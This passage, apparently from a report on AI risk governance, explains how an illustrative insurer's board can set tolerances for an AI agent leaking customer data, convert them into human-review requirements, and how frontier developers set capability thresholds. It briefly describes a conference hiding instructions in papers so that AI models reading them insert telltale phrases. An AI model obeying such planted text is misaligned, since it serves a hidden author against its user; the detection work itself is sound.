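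### Asking about values before incidents

The participants who state the tolerance should give their first answers before anyone presents the incident record, because first answers tend to last. In the reef study, most people kept most of their original estimates after seeing and discussing everyone else's, and the median participant changed only three. If directors hear about a competitor's leak before they answer, it will probably influence an answer that they go on to defend.

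Directors should also answer before they see the staff's risk estimate, so that their answers don't depend on whether the agent can meet them. If they know that the staff expect the agent to make 0.02 disclosures a year, the easiest limit to choose is one slightly above that. The agent then passes, but the directors have only approved the existing risk.

The strongest argument against this order is that it makes the harms abstract. To a director who has never met a victim of a leak, "one disclosure in ten years" sounds like a clerical matter, so that director isn't a neutral judge. A session that leaves out incidents could produce a tolerance the directors would be ashamed of once they saw the consequences. On this view, people don't understand what they agreed to until an incident shocks them.

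This is a good reason to describe harms concretely, but not to base the choice of which harms to describe that way on the news. Each of the six scenarios can include an equally long account of one affected person and an equally plain statement of what usually happens and what happens in the worst cases. The benefits need the same treatment. If directors read about a woman whose former partner learns her new address, they should also read about a man who waits two days for an answer about urgent surgery because the insurer has switched off its agent.

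Balanced descriptions may still lower all the tolerances. That would affect the limits more than the comparisons between harms, which is another reason to ask for comparisons. No trial seems to have tested this order of questions for AI risk tolerances, so the case for it rests on research on anchoring and first answers.

### Preparing the incident record

Staff need the record from the start in order to estimate the risk, and directors see it after their first answers. Its main purpose is to show each event together with the exposure that produced it. For disclosures, the insurer's record might begin as follows:

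| Source | Exposure | Disclosures that reached a stranger | Disclosures that reviewers stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The insurer's agent, three years with full review | 6 million messages | 0 | 7 |
| Similar companies with full review | 100 company-years | 2 | Unknown |
| The competitor's leak | Unknown | 1 incident, 40,000 files | Unknown |

The competitor's leak is now one of three lines, and the empty cells show how little we can learn from it about frequency. The first line also counts uneventful operation, which newspapers don't report.

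But three years without a disclosure are weaker evidence than directors might expect. If the true rate were one disclosure a year, the insurer would have a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year, which is ten times a tolerance of one in ten years. Showing from the record alone that the agent meets that tolerance would take about thirty years without a disclosure.

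The near misses make up for much of this. Reviewers stopped seven disclosures in three years, or 2.3 a year, which fits the expected two. Suppose staff also plant 300 fake disclosures among the replies and the reviewers catch all of them. Reviewers who missed 1% would manage that only 5% of the time, so the real miss rate is probably below 1%, and the rate of actual disclosures is probably below about

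2.3 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.02 a year.

This holds only if the real disclosures are as easy to spot as the fake ones, and the seven cases are a small sample.

The insurer has to define near misses before it can count them, and Thompson lists what should count as one among the open questions for AI. A usable definition here is any draft reply that contained another customer's data and that a reviewer stopped. Each entry should state both what the agent did wrong and what stopped it, because an entry that mentions only the catch makes the system look safer than it is.

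When a scenario has no events to count, the record can list conditions that make the harm more likely. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing general guesses about likelihood with 64 factors that an organization can observe or document, such as how complex the model is and whether anyone has tested it for bias. For the payment scenario, the insurer could record whether the agent can change bank details by itself and whether anyone has tried to trick it into doing so.

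### What AI incident databases can supply

An insurer with few incidents of its own will look for other organizations' incidents in a public database. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw their entries mainly from news reports.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a count of such entries is hard to interpret. The count rises if AI systems do more harm per use, if more people use them, or if journalists pay more attention. An incident also appears only if someone notices the harm, recognizes that AI caused it, records it and reports it, and an editor or a program then picks up the report. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers usually appear. Slow harms that affect many people a little, such as a credit model that penalizes certain postcodes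 in a country where few people speak English, usually don't. For the insurer's set, the databases will contain many entries about leaks and almost none about worse advice for people who write poor English.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media to the AI Incident Database. The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure how much attention it received, because one enthusiastic contributor may have submitted most of them.

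Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' disclosures about such risks, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products might be unusually harmful, but they are also unusually popular and famous, and the incident databases overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world.

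What is missing is a denominator, the number of uses or users among which the incidents occurred. Mengesha and colleagues show how much difference one can make. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the OECD's database rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Once the researchers had removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They then used figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use to work out the totals:

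| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations on these subjects | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The chatbots became safer per conversation while the total harm grew by about two-thirds. A company would have seen an improvement if its limit was per conversation and a deterioration if its limit was per year. These figures are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. The researchers' own model gives only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling.

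New reporting laws won't supply the missing numbers soon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires the authorities to publish the incident reports they receive.

The databases still show that a kind of harm is possible, often describe how it came about, and put a lower bound on how many times it has happened. The insurer can search them for scenarios it has overlooked and for causes that might also exist in its own system. It shouldn't calculate a rate from them. To work out what data a rate would require, it can use the question format that Mengesha and colleagues recommend: among a stated group with a stated exposure, how many harms occur in a stated period? For the insurer, that would be "Among customers who message an AI agent with full human review, how many have their medical history sent to a stranger each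 year?" The insurer can't answer this from any public database, but a group of insurers could answer it by pooling their logs.

### Private answers, discussion and revised answers

Three established protocols organize the session itself:

| Protocol | How participants influence one another | Where the final answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | They see anonymized answers from the others between rounds | Individual answers, revised over several rounds |
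| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | They talk, with a facilitator's guidance | A joint answer that the group agrees on |
| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | They answer privately, see everyone's answers and then talk | A second round of private answers, which an analyst combines |

All three are used to estimate uncertain quantities, so the insurer's staff could use any of them for the leak rate with little change. SHELF, for instance, provides documents, templates and software for producing probability distributions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate AI risk. Each expert studies the risk model alone and gives estimates with written reasons, the group discusses its disagreements, and each expert then revises their estimates.

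IDEA is the easiest method to adapt for tolerances because it never requires agreement. In SHELF, as Gosling (2018) describes it, a facilitator guides the group toward a consensus. This is reasonable when experts disagree about evidence, which they can show each other. When directors disagree about values, one who would accept one disclosure in ten years may give in to a colleague who calls any disclosure unacceptable, because the colleague's position sounds better in the minutes. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* has already used IDEA to score emerging issues instead of estimating probabilities. The organizers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds and didn't seek a consensus, so that peer pressure wouldn't distort the scores.

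In the first round, each of the insurer's directors writes an answer alone and gives a reason for it. Hanea and colleagues report that all the protocols they compare require private first answers, which protect the group from dominant members. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that more confident people are no more accurate on average, so a member's dominance is no reason to trust their answer more.

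The facilitator then shows all the answers without names and opens the discussion. In the reef study, the facilitator asked people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning, which is a good way to find out whether they had understood the question. After the discussion, staff present the incident record and their risk estimate, and the directors answer again in private. Anyone who changes an answer writes down why. The facilitator then works out whether that is a reason to change a tolerance, such as "I hadn't realized that a leaked address could put someone in danger," or a reason to check the risk estimate, such as "It happened to our competitor."

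The evidence that the second round helps comes from estimates. Of the 44 people in the reef study who revised their best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. But the groups' combined estimates improved in only about half of the cases where they changed. The study also had no control group, so people might have improved simply by thinking again. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that the crowd became more accurate when people deliberated, but not when they only made a second attempt.

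These results can't show that discussion improves a tolerance. Discussion can still correct misunderstandings and supply facts about the harm, and it forces people to give reasons that others can challenge. It is unknown whether one protocol does this better than another, even for estimates. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare protocols properly.

### Combining and documenting the answers

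Suppose seven directors give these final answers for the acceptable number of serious disclosures in ten years:

0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 20.

The seven directors' answers average 3.7, nearly four times what most of them would accept, because one director said 20. The median is 1, which can be read as a majority decision because five of the seven could accept that limit and five would reject anything looser.

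Some methods for combining estimates give more weight to people who have done well on test questions with known answers. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) warns that these methods often leave only a very small minority of experts with any influence, and in many cases just one. That may be acceptable if it makes estimates more accurate, but tolerances have no correct answers to score people against, and giving one director all the weight would make that director's values the company's policy.

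The median can also hide a split. If three directors answer 0.1 and four answer 10, the median is 10, and the company would adopt a limit a hundred times looser than nearly half of its board wants. Hanea and colleagues mention an argument for giving decision makers the separate answers when schools of thought differ widely. The board would then have to debate the two positions and vote. The private answers inform this vote, but the vote should be on the record because directors are accountable for the limit.

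The written record should contain the exact questions and their order, both rounds of answers and the reasons for them, the cost and benefits the directors had in mind, and any incident that was in the news that week. If someone asks for a stricter limit after the next leak, the company can then check whether the leak revealed anything the directors hadn't already considered.

### What debiasing can achieve

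Telling people about availability bias may do little to reduce it. Bojke and colleagues reviewed trials of methods for reducing bias in expert judgment and found that simply warning people not to be biased is largely ineffective. An early experiment with groups of students found no benefit from asking them why their estimates might be wrong or from appointing one of them as devil's advocate.

More thorough training has had mixed results. A program that taught petroleum engineering students about biases and strategies for avoiding them reduced overconfidence but not anchoring. In another study, interactive training did reduce anchoring among members of the general public, but the tests used the kind of puzzles psychologists use to demonstrate the bias. Directors who learn to resist anchoring in such puzzles may still be swayed by a headline.

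Changing the question has worked more consistently. People are less overconfident when asked separately for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a middle value than when asked for a single range. Bojke and colleagues think this works because each question makes people consider different possibilities. They also found good evidence that repeated feedback helps, which is why weather forecasters are well calibrated. But nobody can give a director feedback on the accuracy of a tolerance.

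Most of this research measures overconfidence in estimates, not shifts in preference after a shock. Hanea and colleagues still list "Does de-biasing work?" among the open questions of their field. The insurer should therefore expect little from an opening talk about availability bias and rely more on the design of the session. It can also borrow the practice of asking for bounds separately. The facilitator first asks for a frequency so high that the director would certainly switch the agent off, then for one so low that the director would see no need to spend more on prevention, and only then for the limit in between. If the two bounds are one a year and one in fifty years, the gap at least shows how uncertain the final answer is.

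### Testing the answers

A tolerance can't be accurate, but the insurer can test whether it is stable by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the director's answer shifts. Small shifts are harmless, since the agent with full review passes whether the director accepts one disclosure in ten years or one in five. The agent would fail if the answer moved to one in a hundred years. The insurer should disqualify an answer if an irrelevant change shifts it enough to lead to a different restriction and the director can't give a reason for the shift.

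The facilitator repeats the questions six weeks later, in a different order and without showing the earlier answers. Changing the unit, for example to disclosures per 20 million messages, makes it harder for people to repeat a number they remember. Answers can stay stable for that long, since the top executives in Spetzler's study gave consistent answers about money after six months. If an answer has changed enough to affect the restriction, and nothing relevant has happened in the meantime, the first answer probably reflected the person's mood at the time.

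**Reword gains as losses.** The facilitator can describe the same trade-off in two ways, several weeks apart:

> Would you pay $1 million a year for full review, which would prevent about two serious disclosures a year?

> Full review is in place. Would you end it to save $1 million a year if that would lead to about two additional serious disclosures a year?

Some directors will refuse both. The first refusal implies that preventing a disclosure is worth less than about $500,000, and the second implies that it is worth more. Such a director prefers whatever the company is already doing. Neither answer can support a limit until the director has seen both answers side by side and chosen one.

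**The facilitator can test an answer by multiplying the harm by ten.** If directors accept an incident that exposes ten customers once in 50 years, the facilitator asks how often they would accept one that exposes a hundred. Once in 500 years keeps the expected number of exposed customers the same. A somewhat higher frequency may also be defensible, for instance if part of the harm is the loss of public trust after an incident of any size. But a director who gives the same frequency for both has probably ignored the number of customers, so that answer shouldn't be used for any scenario in which the size of the incident can vary.

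To test whether a vivid incident changes the answers, a random half of the participants can read about an unrelated AI failure before everyone answers. This test works poorly with a board because it has too few members. If four of eight directors read the account, they would give the four strictest answers one time in 70 even if the account had no effect, and any less extreme pattern could easily be a coincidence. A panel of several hundred customers is large enough.

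If the readers' limits are so much stricter that they would change the restriction, the insurer should let everyone read the account and ask again some weeks later. It shouldn't simply keep the other half's answers, because the account may have helped its readers imagine the harm. If the difference was only a passing shock, the readers' answers will move back toward the others'. If everyone ends up with a stricter limit, the original scenarios were probably too abstract.

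**An organization can test its answer against its past decisions.** Suppose the insurer's mail room has sent about three medical letters a year to wrong addresses for a decade, and the board once turned down a $100,000-a-year address check that would have prevented all of these errors. The board refused to pay about $33,000 to prevent each disclosure by post, yet it pays $500,000 to prevent one by the agent. Its limit on disclosures by the agent is also 30 times stricter than the rate it accepts from the mail room.

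There could be good reasons for the difference. A fault in the agent could expose thousands of people at once, which a clerk mailing a letter can't do. Or the directors may decide that they have neglected the mail room. Past decisions carry no more authority than the new answer, since they may have come from habit or a tight budget. The answer fails only if the directors can neither justify the difference nor say which of the two decisions they would change.

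When an answer fails a test, the director has to resolve the conflict, because averaging the answers would produce a number that nobody has endorsed. If most of the answers fail and the directors can't resolve the conflicts, the board doesn't yet have a tolerance for that harm, however precise its numbers look. If it still needs a limit while the agent is running, it could adopt the stricter of the conflicting answers for six months, record that the limit is provisional, and set a date for asking again.

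## Turning a stated tolerance into restrictions on AI use

The people who run an AI agent need to know how many replies an employee must read, how many messages the agent may answer, and when to switch it off. A board that accepts one serious disclosure in ten years hasn't set these limits, but staff can work them out from that tolerance if they can estimate how often the agent makes this kind of mistake and how often the safeguards catch it.

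### From a yearly allowance to a rule

For the illustrative insurer, the conversion has five steps:

1. Define the harm precisely enough that two people would count the same cases. Here, the agent sends one customer's medical history or address to another.
2. Divide the yearly allowance by the yearly volume. One disclosure in ten years is 0.1 a year, or one per 20 million messages.
3. Estimate the error rate without safeguards. The agent makes about one serious disclosure per million messages, which is 20 times the allowance.
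4. Credit the safeguards. Reviewers may let through only one disclosure in 20, so they must catch at least 95%.
5. Compare and choose a restriction. The insurer's reviewers catch 99%, so the agent may stay in use as long as an employee reads every reply.

For a tolerance of T harms a year, N messages a year and an error rate of *p* per message, the formula is

required catch rate = 1 − T / (N × *p*).

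Aviation's limit of one in a billion came from a similar calculation. According to the FAA, British regulators writing rules for Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They guessed aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance, or one per billion hours. The insurer could likewise divide its 0.1 a year among causes, with perhaps 0.04 for mixed-up names, 0.03 for wrong attachments, and 0.03 for causes nobody has thought of yet.

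Several restrictions may satisfy the same tolerance. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which proposes a way to control the risk of AI agents, first finds all the settings that meet the risk target and then chooses among them partly by how often they require a human. If the insurer's reviewers picked replies at random, they would have to read 96% of them. But suppose the agent opens a customer's file for only a fifth of its replies, and these account for 98% of the disclosures. Reviewing only these replies would leave

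2 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06 disclosures a year,

which meets the tolerance for $200,000 a year instead of $1 million.

Better targeting could in theory save far more. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the smallest share of outputs that a system must hold back when its error rate μ exceeds the target α. If the worst error counts as 1, that share is (μ − α)/(1 − α). A system with 24% errors and a 10% target must hold back at least 15.6% of its outputs. For the insurer, the formula gives about two replies a year, but its employees have to read hundreds of thousands because nobody knows which two to hold back.

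The model's own confidence doesn't reliably identify them. The models Kotte tested reported average confidence of 74% to 97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that limited review time should also go where a reviewer can fix the error. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name and the reviewer can't see the file, reading the reply won't help the reviewer fix the mistake.

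### Three answers from the same board

Suppose the insurer's board could have given any of three answers, depending on how and when someone asked. All three are illustrative.

| The board's answer | Allowance | Catch rate needed at full volume | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One disclosure in ten years | 1 per 20 million messages | 95% | An employee reads every reply |
| One disclosure in a hundred years | 1 per 200 million messages | 99.5% | A second reviewer, or half the messages with review at 99% |
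| Never | None | 100% | Switch the agent off |

The directors might say "one in ten years" in a quiet month, if the question mentions the shorter waiting times and the cost of review. The same directors might say "one in a hundred years" if the facilitator had used that figure as an example, or if they had heard that staff expect one disclosure every fifty years and wanted to improve on that. In the week after a competitor's leak, they would naturally say "never", especially if the question is "Is it ever acceptable to send a customer's medical history to a stranger?"

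The agent, the reviewers and the customers are the same in all three rows, so a board that moves from the first row to the third because of a headline has banned the service without learning anything about it.

Doing the arithmetic during the session can also end some arguments early. Full review satisfies any tolerance of 0.02 disclosures a year (one in fifty years) or more, so directors split between one disclosure in five years and one in forty don't need to agree on a figure. They only need to discuss whether anyone would insist on fewer than one in fifty years.

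### What a clean record can prove

An organization can check a restriction by waiting to see whether any disclosures happen, but this can take decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of three" that drug-safety staff use for side effects they haven't seen. If none of *n* patients had the side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/*n*. By this rule, the insurer's 30-year wait to check a tolerance of one disclosure in ten years amounts to 60 million messages without a disclosure. Checking a tolerance of one in a hundred years would take 600 million such messages, or 300 years, and no number of messages could show that a tolerance of "never" had been met.

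Even a good agent could easily fail this test. If its true rate is 0.02 disclosures a year, a fifth of the board's limit, it still has a 45% chance of at least one disclosure in the 30 years. After one disclosure, the insurer would need about 47 years in total.

The insurer would also have to notice every disclosure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the insurer relies on complaints and only one in five affected customers complains, the 30 years become 150.

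Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a death rate as low as 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. That is about 12.5 years of driving day and night for 100 cars. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence. An insurer is worse off, since it will probably replace the model behind its agent many times in 30 years, and each replacement makes the earlier record less relevant.

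### Evidence that can replace decades of waiting

The insurer can avoid most of the wait by measuring separately how often the agent drafts a disclosure and how often reviewers miss one. In the insurer's record, reviewers stopped seven disclosures in three years, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 4.4 a year. They also caught all 300 fake disclosures that staff had planted, so they probably miss at most 1%. Together, these figures give

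4.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.044 disclosures a year.

Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold at least 90% of the time. The result supports a tolerance of 0.1 a year but not one of 0.01. To support the stricter tolerance, reviewers would have to catch about 1,300 planted disclosures in a row. Reading them would take about 22 hours at a minute each, whereas testing that tolerance by waiting would take 300 years.

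The calculation assumes that real disclosures are as easy to catch as planted ones. The FAA warns that safety analyses often assume failures are independent when in practice they may not be, and it wants specific studies of the question. Suppose one in twenty of the agent's disclosures involves two customers with the same name and looks correct to anyone who can't see the customer's file. With two disclosing drafts a year, about 0.12 a year would get through, which is over the limit, even if reviewers caught every planted disclosure. The insurer should model its planted disclosures on faults that have occurred and let reviewers see the customer's file.

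A catch rate of 99% is also high compared with what human reviewers achieve elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. At that rate, the insurer's reviewers would let through 0.24 disclosures a year. Private data may be easier to spot than a clinical error, but a reviewer who almost never sees a disclosure may stop looking for one.

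Published error rates are too coarse to replace the insurer's own. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which GPT-4 replied to messages from teenage patients and people writing on their behalf. Fewer than 1% of its replies disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. At the insurer's volume, 1% would be 20,000 replies a year.

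Newer methods estimate very rare failures from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, then uses the statistics of extreme values to predict failures in a larger deployment. It tested these predictions for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, so 2,000 test messages could be enough to predict failures over one year at the insurer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably predict the worst-case risk on the rest.

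These forecasts depend on customers continuing to send the same kinds of messages. Limits that Kotte set on one dataset failed in 14 of 16 cases when applied to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target. The insurer should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or lets the agent handle a new kind of request.

A safety margin covers what the tests could miss. The insurer can first compare the tolerance with the upper limit of 0.044 instead of its best estimate of 0.02, then list the remaining reasons for doubt and estimate the size of each. If volume might grow by 25% before the next review, and reviewers might miss real disclosures 1.6 times as often as planted ones, the margin is 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, and the threshold is 0.05 a year. Full review narrowly passes, but reviewing only the replies that use a customer's file fails because, on the cautious figures, it would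 let through 0.13 disclosures a year.

Writing down the reasons for the margin also makes it harder to change the margin just because of an incident in the news. After a frightening leak at another organization, a risk team could leave the board's stated tolerance alone and quietly raise the margin from 2 to 20, which would have the same effect as tightening the tolerance without a vote.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing, which the FAA calls a latent failure. If the software that sends the agent's replies to reviewers broke and they went straight to customers, about three-quarters of the yearly allowance would be gone in two weeks. Planting a few fake replies every day would reveal the fault much sooner.

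### What a restriction costs

Whoever takes over the agent's work will also make mistakes. Suppose an employee needs six minutes to write a reply, at $30 an hour, and employees send private data to the wrong customer once per 2 million replies, half as often as the agent does without review. The options then compare as follows:

| Restriction | Disclosures a year by the agent | Disclosures a year by employees | Staff cost a year |
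| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee reads every reply | 0.02 | 0 | $1 million |
| Two employees read every reply | 0.0002 | 0 | $2 million |
| Employees answer half the messages | 0.01 | 0.5 | $3.5 million |
| Employees answer all the messages | 0 | 1 | $6 million |

In this example, switching the agent off would cause fifty times as many disclosures as keeping it with full review, and would cost six times as much. Customers would also go back to waiting two days for an answer. Having a colleague check every employee's reply would reduce disclosures to 0.01 a year, which is still not the insurer's "never", and would raise the cost to $7 million.

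The employees' error rate is invented, so the insurer should measure its own. But employees would have to misdirect fewer than one reply in 100 million to do better than the reviewed agent. A company whose mail room sends three medical letters a year to wrong addresses has little reason to expect that. The tolerance should cover every reply to a customer, whoever writes it. Otherwise the insurer could meet its limit by moving replies to a department where nobody counts the disclosures.

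The second row depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. If neither can see the customer's file, the second reviewer will miss the same mixed-up names as the first, and the extra $1 million will buy much less.

Review may also cost more than the table suggests. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, full review would cost the insurer $4.5 million a year. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them, and that the time savings were inconsistent. One minute per reply is realistic only if reviewers check for private data and don't edit the wording.

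### Unapproved AI tools

Employees who suddenly have 2 million more messages to answer may turn to AI tools that the company hasn't approved. The best measurement of how people behave under a ban comes from the machine learning conference ICML, which hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). An AI model that read a paper would usually include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had explicitly agreed not to use AI. Those 795 were about 1% of all reviews, including reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI. The true number of violations was probably higher, since the check caught only people who pasted in the model's text without changing much.

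Employees report far more unapproved use than that. In a 2026 survey by the software company PagerDuty, two-thirds of 1,250 office workers at large companies said they had used AI tools at work that they believed their employer didn't permit. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that in another survey, nearly a third of employees said they would continue even under a ban with possible disciplinary action. According to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees found that up to a third were using AI without oversight from their IT department. The figures vary partly because having broken a rule once, working without oversight and expecting to defy a ban are different things.

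None of these surveys compares the same workplaces before and after a ban, so they can't show how much unapproved use a ban creates. The employer's attitude seems to affect whether workers use AI, though. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. Among workers whose employers provided no encouragement, chatbots or training, 41% had used a chatbot at work, compared with 76% of those whose employers provided encouragement alone. Only about 6% of workers faced an outright ban, and bans persisted in some occupations that handle sensitive data, such as financial advice. An insurer that banned AI would probably reduce its use a good deal but not end it.

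The AI use that remains could be riskier than the use the company gave up. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the Shadows*, three-quarters of employees who use unapproved tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with them, often including customer data. If the insurer's employees pasted one customer message in twenty into a personal chatbot account, 100,000 messages a year would leave the company. Each would go to a technology company instead of a stranger who might misuse it, so the harm per message is probably much smaller. But this is a separate harm that needs its own tolerance, and it wouldn't appear in the insurer's logs.

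Offering employees an approved AI tool only partly keeps them from using others. In an early 2026 Gartner survey reported by Dynamic Business, 88% of employees with access to a company AI tool also used personal ones for work, mainly to save time. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. Because some people hide their use, the insurer could survey employees anonymously before and after a restriction and treat the use they report as a minimum.

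Bans also burden some employees more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI on personal laptops because working without it made them slower than their colleagues. An insurer that restricts AI can avoid putting employees in this position by approving a secure tool for those who need it.

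### Recording how the restriction follows from the tolerance

If the insurer records only "an employee must read every reply", nobody will know two years later which part of the rule came from the board's values and which from an old test result. The record should keep them separate:

| Entry | The insurer's record | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance | At most 0.1 serious disclosures a year, whoever writes the reply | The board |
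| Margin | A factor of 2, for growth and hard-to-spot disclosures, so the threshold is 0.05 | The risk team, with written reasons |
| Estimate | At most 4.4 disclosing drafts a year, of which reviewers miss at most 1% | Data staff, after new tests |
| Restriction | An employee reads every reply | The system owner, when the risk team confirms the calculation |

The FAA asks aircraft makers for something similar. In their analysis, makers should trace the work behind each conclusion, give the sources of failure rates, support their assumptions and list anything the crew has to do. When a maker modifies an aircraft, it must at least assess how the change affects the earlier analysis. Sometimes it only has to state that the earlier analysis still applies, but it may need a new way to show that the aircraft complies. The numerical limits have stayed the same since Concorde.

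Suppose the insurer's engineers add an automatic check of the recipient's identity, and it blocks all 150 disclosures that staff plant to test it. The check then probably misses at most 2% of disclosures, so about 0.09 drafts containing one would reach the reviewers each year. If reviewers catch these as well as they catch others, they could read a random half of the replies and let through about 0.044 disclosures a year, still below the threshold. Reading the other half would cost more than $11 million for each disclosure prevented. The system owner can therefore halve the review and save $500,000 a year without asking the board to accept more harm.

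The same record can also require tighter restrictions. If a new model drafts twice as many disclosures, the insurer has to improve its safeguards or reduce the volume, and the manager who runs the agent can't argue that the board never asked for either.

A ban needs an entry of this kind more than any other restriction does. If the board records only "never", no test result could bring the agent back, however low the error rate. A board that switches the agent off because it doesn't trust the reviewers should record the catch rate that would change its mind and how staff would have to demonstrate it.

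## How frontier AI developers set capability thresholds

The illustrative insurer can calculate its restrictions because it counts its messages and tests its reviewers, but the company that built its AI model can't do the same for the harms that worry it most. Nobody knows how many biological attacks a model causes per million messages, and waiting to find out would be unacceptable. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, therefore test whether a model can help with such an attack. If it can, it has crossed a capability threshold, and they have to add safeguards or hold it back.

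Developers publish their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. These documents describe dangerous abilities in some detail but don't specify what probability of harm the company would accept.

### How a capability threshold implies a tolerance

Before release, a developer can test whether a model can break into a practice network. To estimate the probability of a real attack, the developer would also have to know how many people will try, whether they have enough money and skill, how often safeguards will stop them, and how well their targets are defended. Most of this depends on people outside the company.

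Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, propose that developers use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A developer first defines risk thresholds, such as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. It then uses these to set capability thresholds, which it mainly relies on when deciding whether to release a model. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

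Suppose the developer of the illustrative insurer's model will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that the model makes possible a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Its risk staff expect 20 capable groups to try each year. The model may then raise the chance of success in each attempt by at most

0.001 / 20 = 1 in 20,000.

If safeguards keep 90% of these groups from getting the model's help, only two groups a year will get it, and the limit per attempt rises to 1 in 2,000. Experts then have to judge what score on practice attacks would indicate that a model improves an attacker's chances by each of these amounts. The developer needs the safeguards once a model reaches the lower score, and they are no longer enough once it reaches the higher one.

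The calculation also works backwards. If the developer had picked the lower score without discussing probabilities, it would still be accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance a year with 20 groups trying, and about 1 in 100 with 200. An unchanged capability threshold can therefore allow more risk over time as more groups try.

Risk estimates that are too unreliable to decide a release can still help set a capability threshold, mostly because staff can do this work earlier. They can convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold months before a particular model is waiting for approval, publish their assumptions and add a safety margin. If outsiders think that 200 groups will try, they can say so, and everyone can see how much that changes the threshold.

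Later work links abilities and safeguards more explicitly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* pairs each level of danger with a required level of control. In its example, if a model reaches the lower test score, safeguards must stop at least 90% of attackers. Expert estimates like those in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* could supply the numbers that connect danger levels to control levels.

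### What the European Union requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires each company that signs it to define measurable risk tiers for every systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, based on what its models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so the company has to think about a dangerous level of ability before a model gets there. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use other criteria.

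The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. It must include a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could set their tiers at very different levels of danger and both comply, unless the European authorities rejected one company's justification.

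### What three developers say about acceptable risk

The documents of three leading developers differ in the harms they cover and in the standard for going ahead:

| Developer | Harm in view | What triggers safeguards | Standard for going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation | Remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" |
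| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Four capability thresholds | Benefits justify the risks; a "strong argument" for safety is recommended to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined | Critical Capability Levels | No probability stated |

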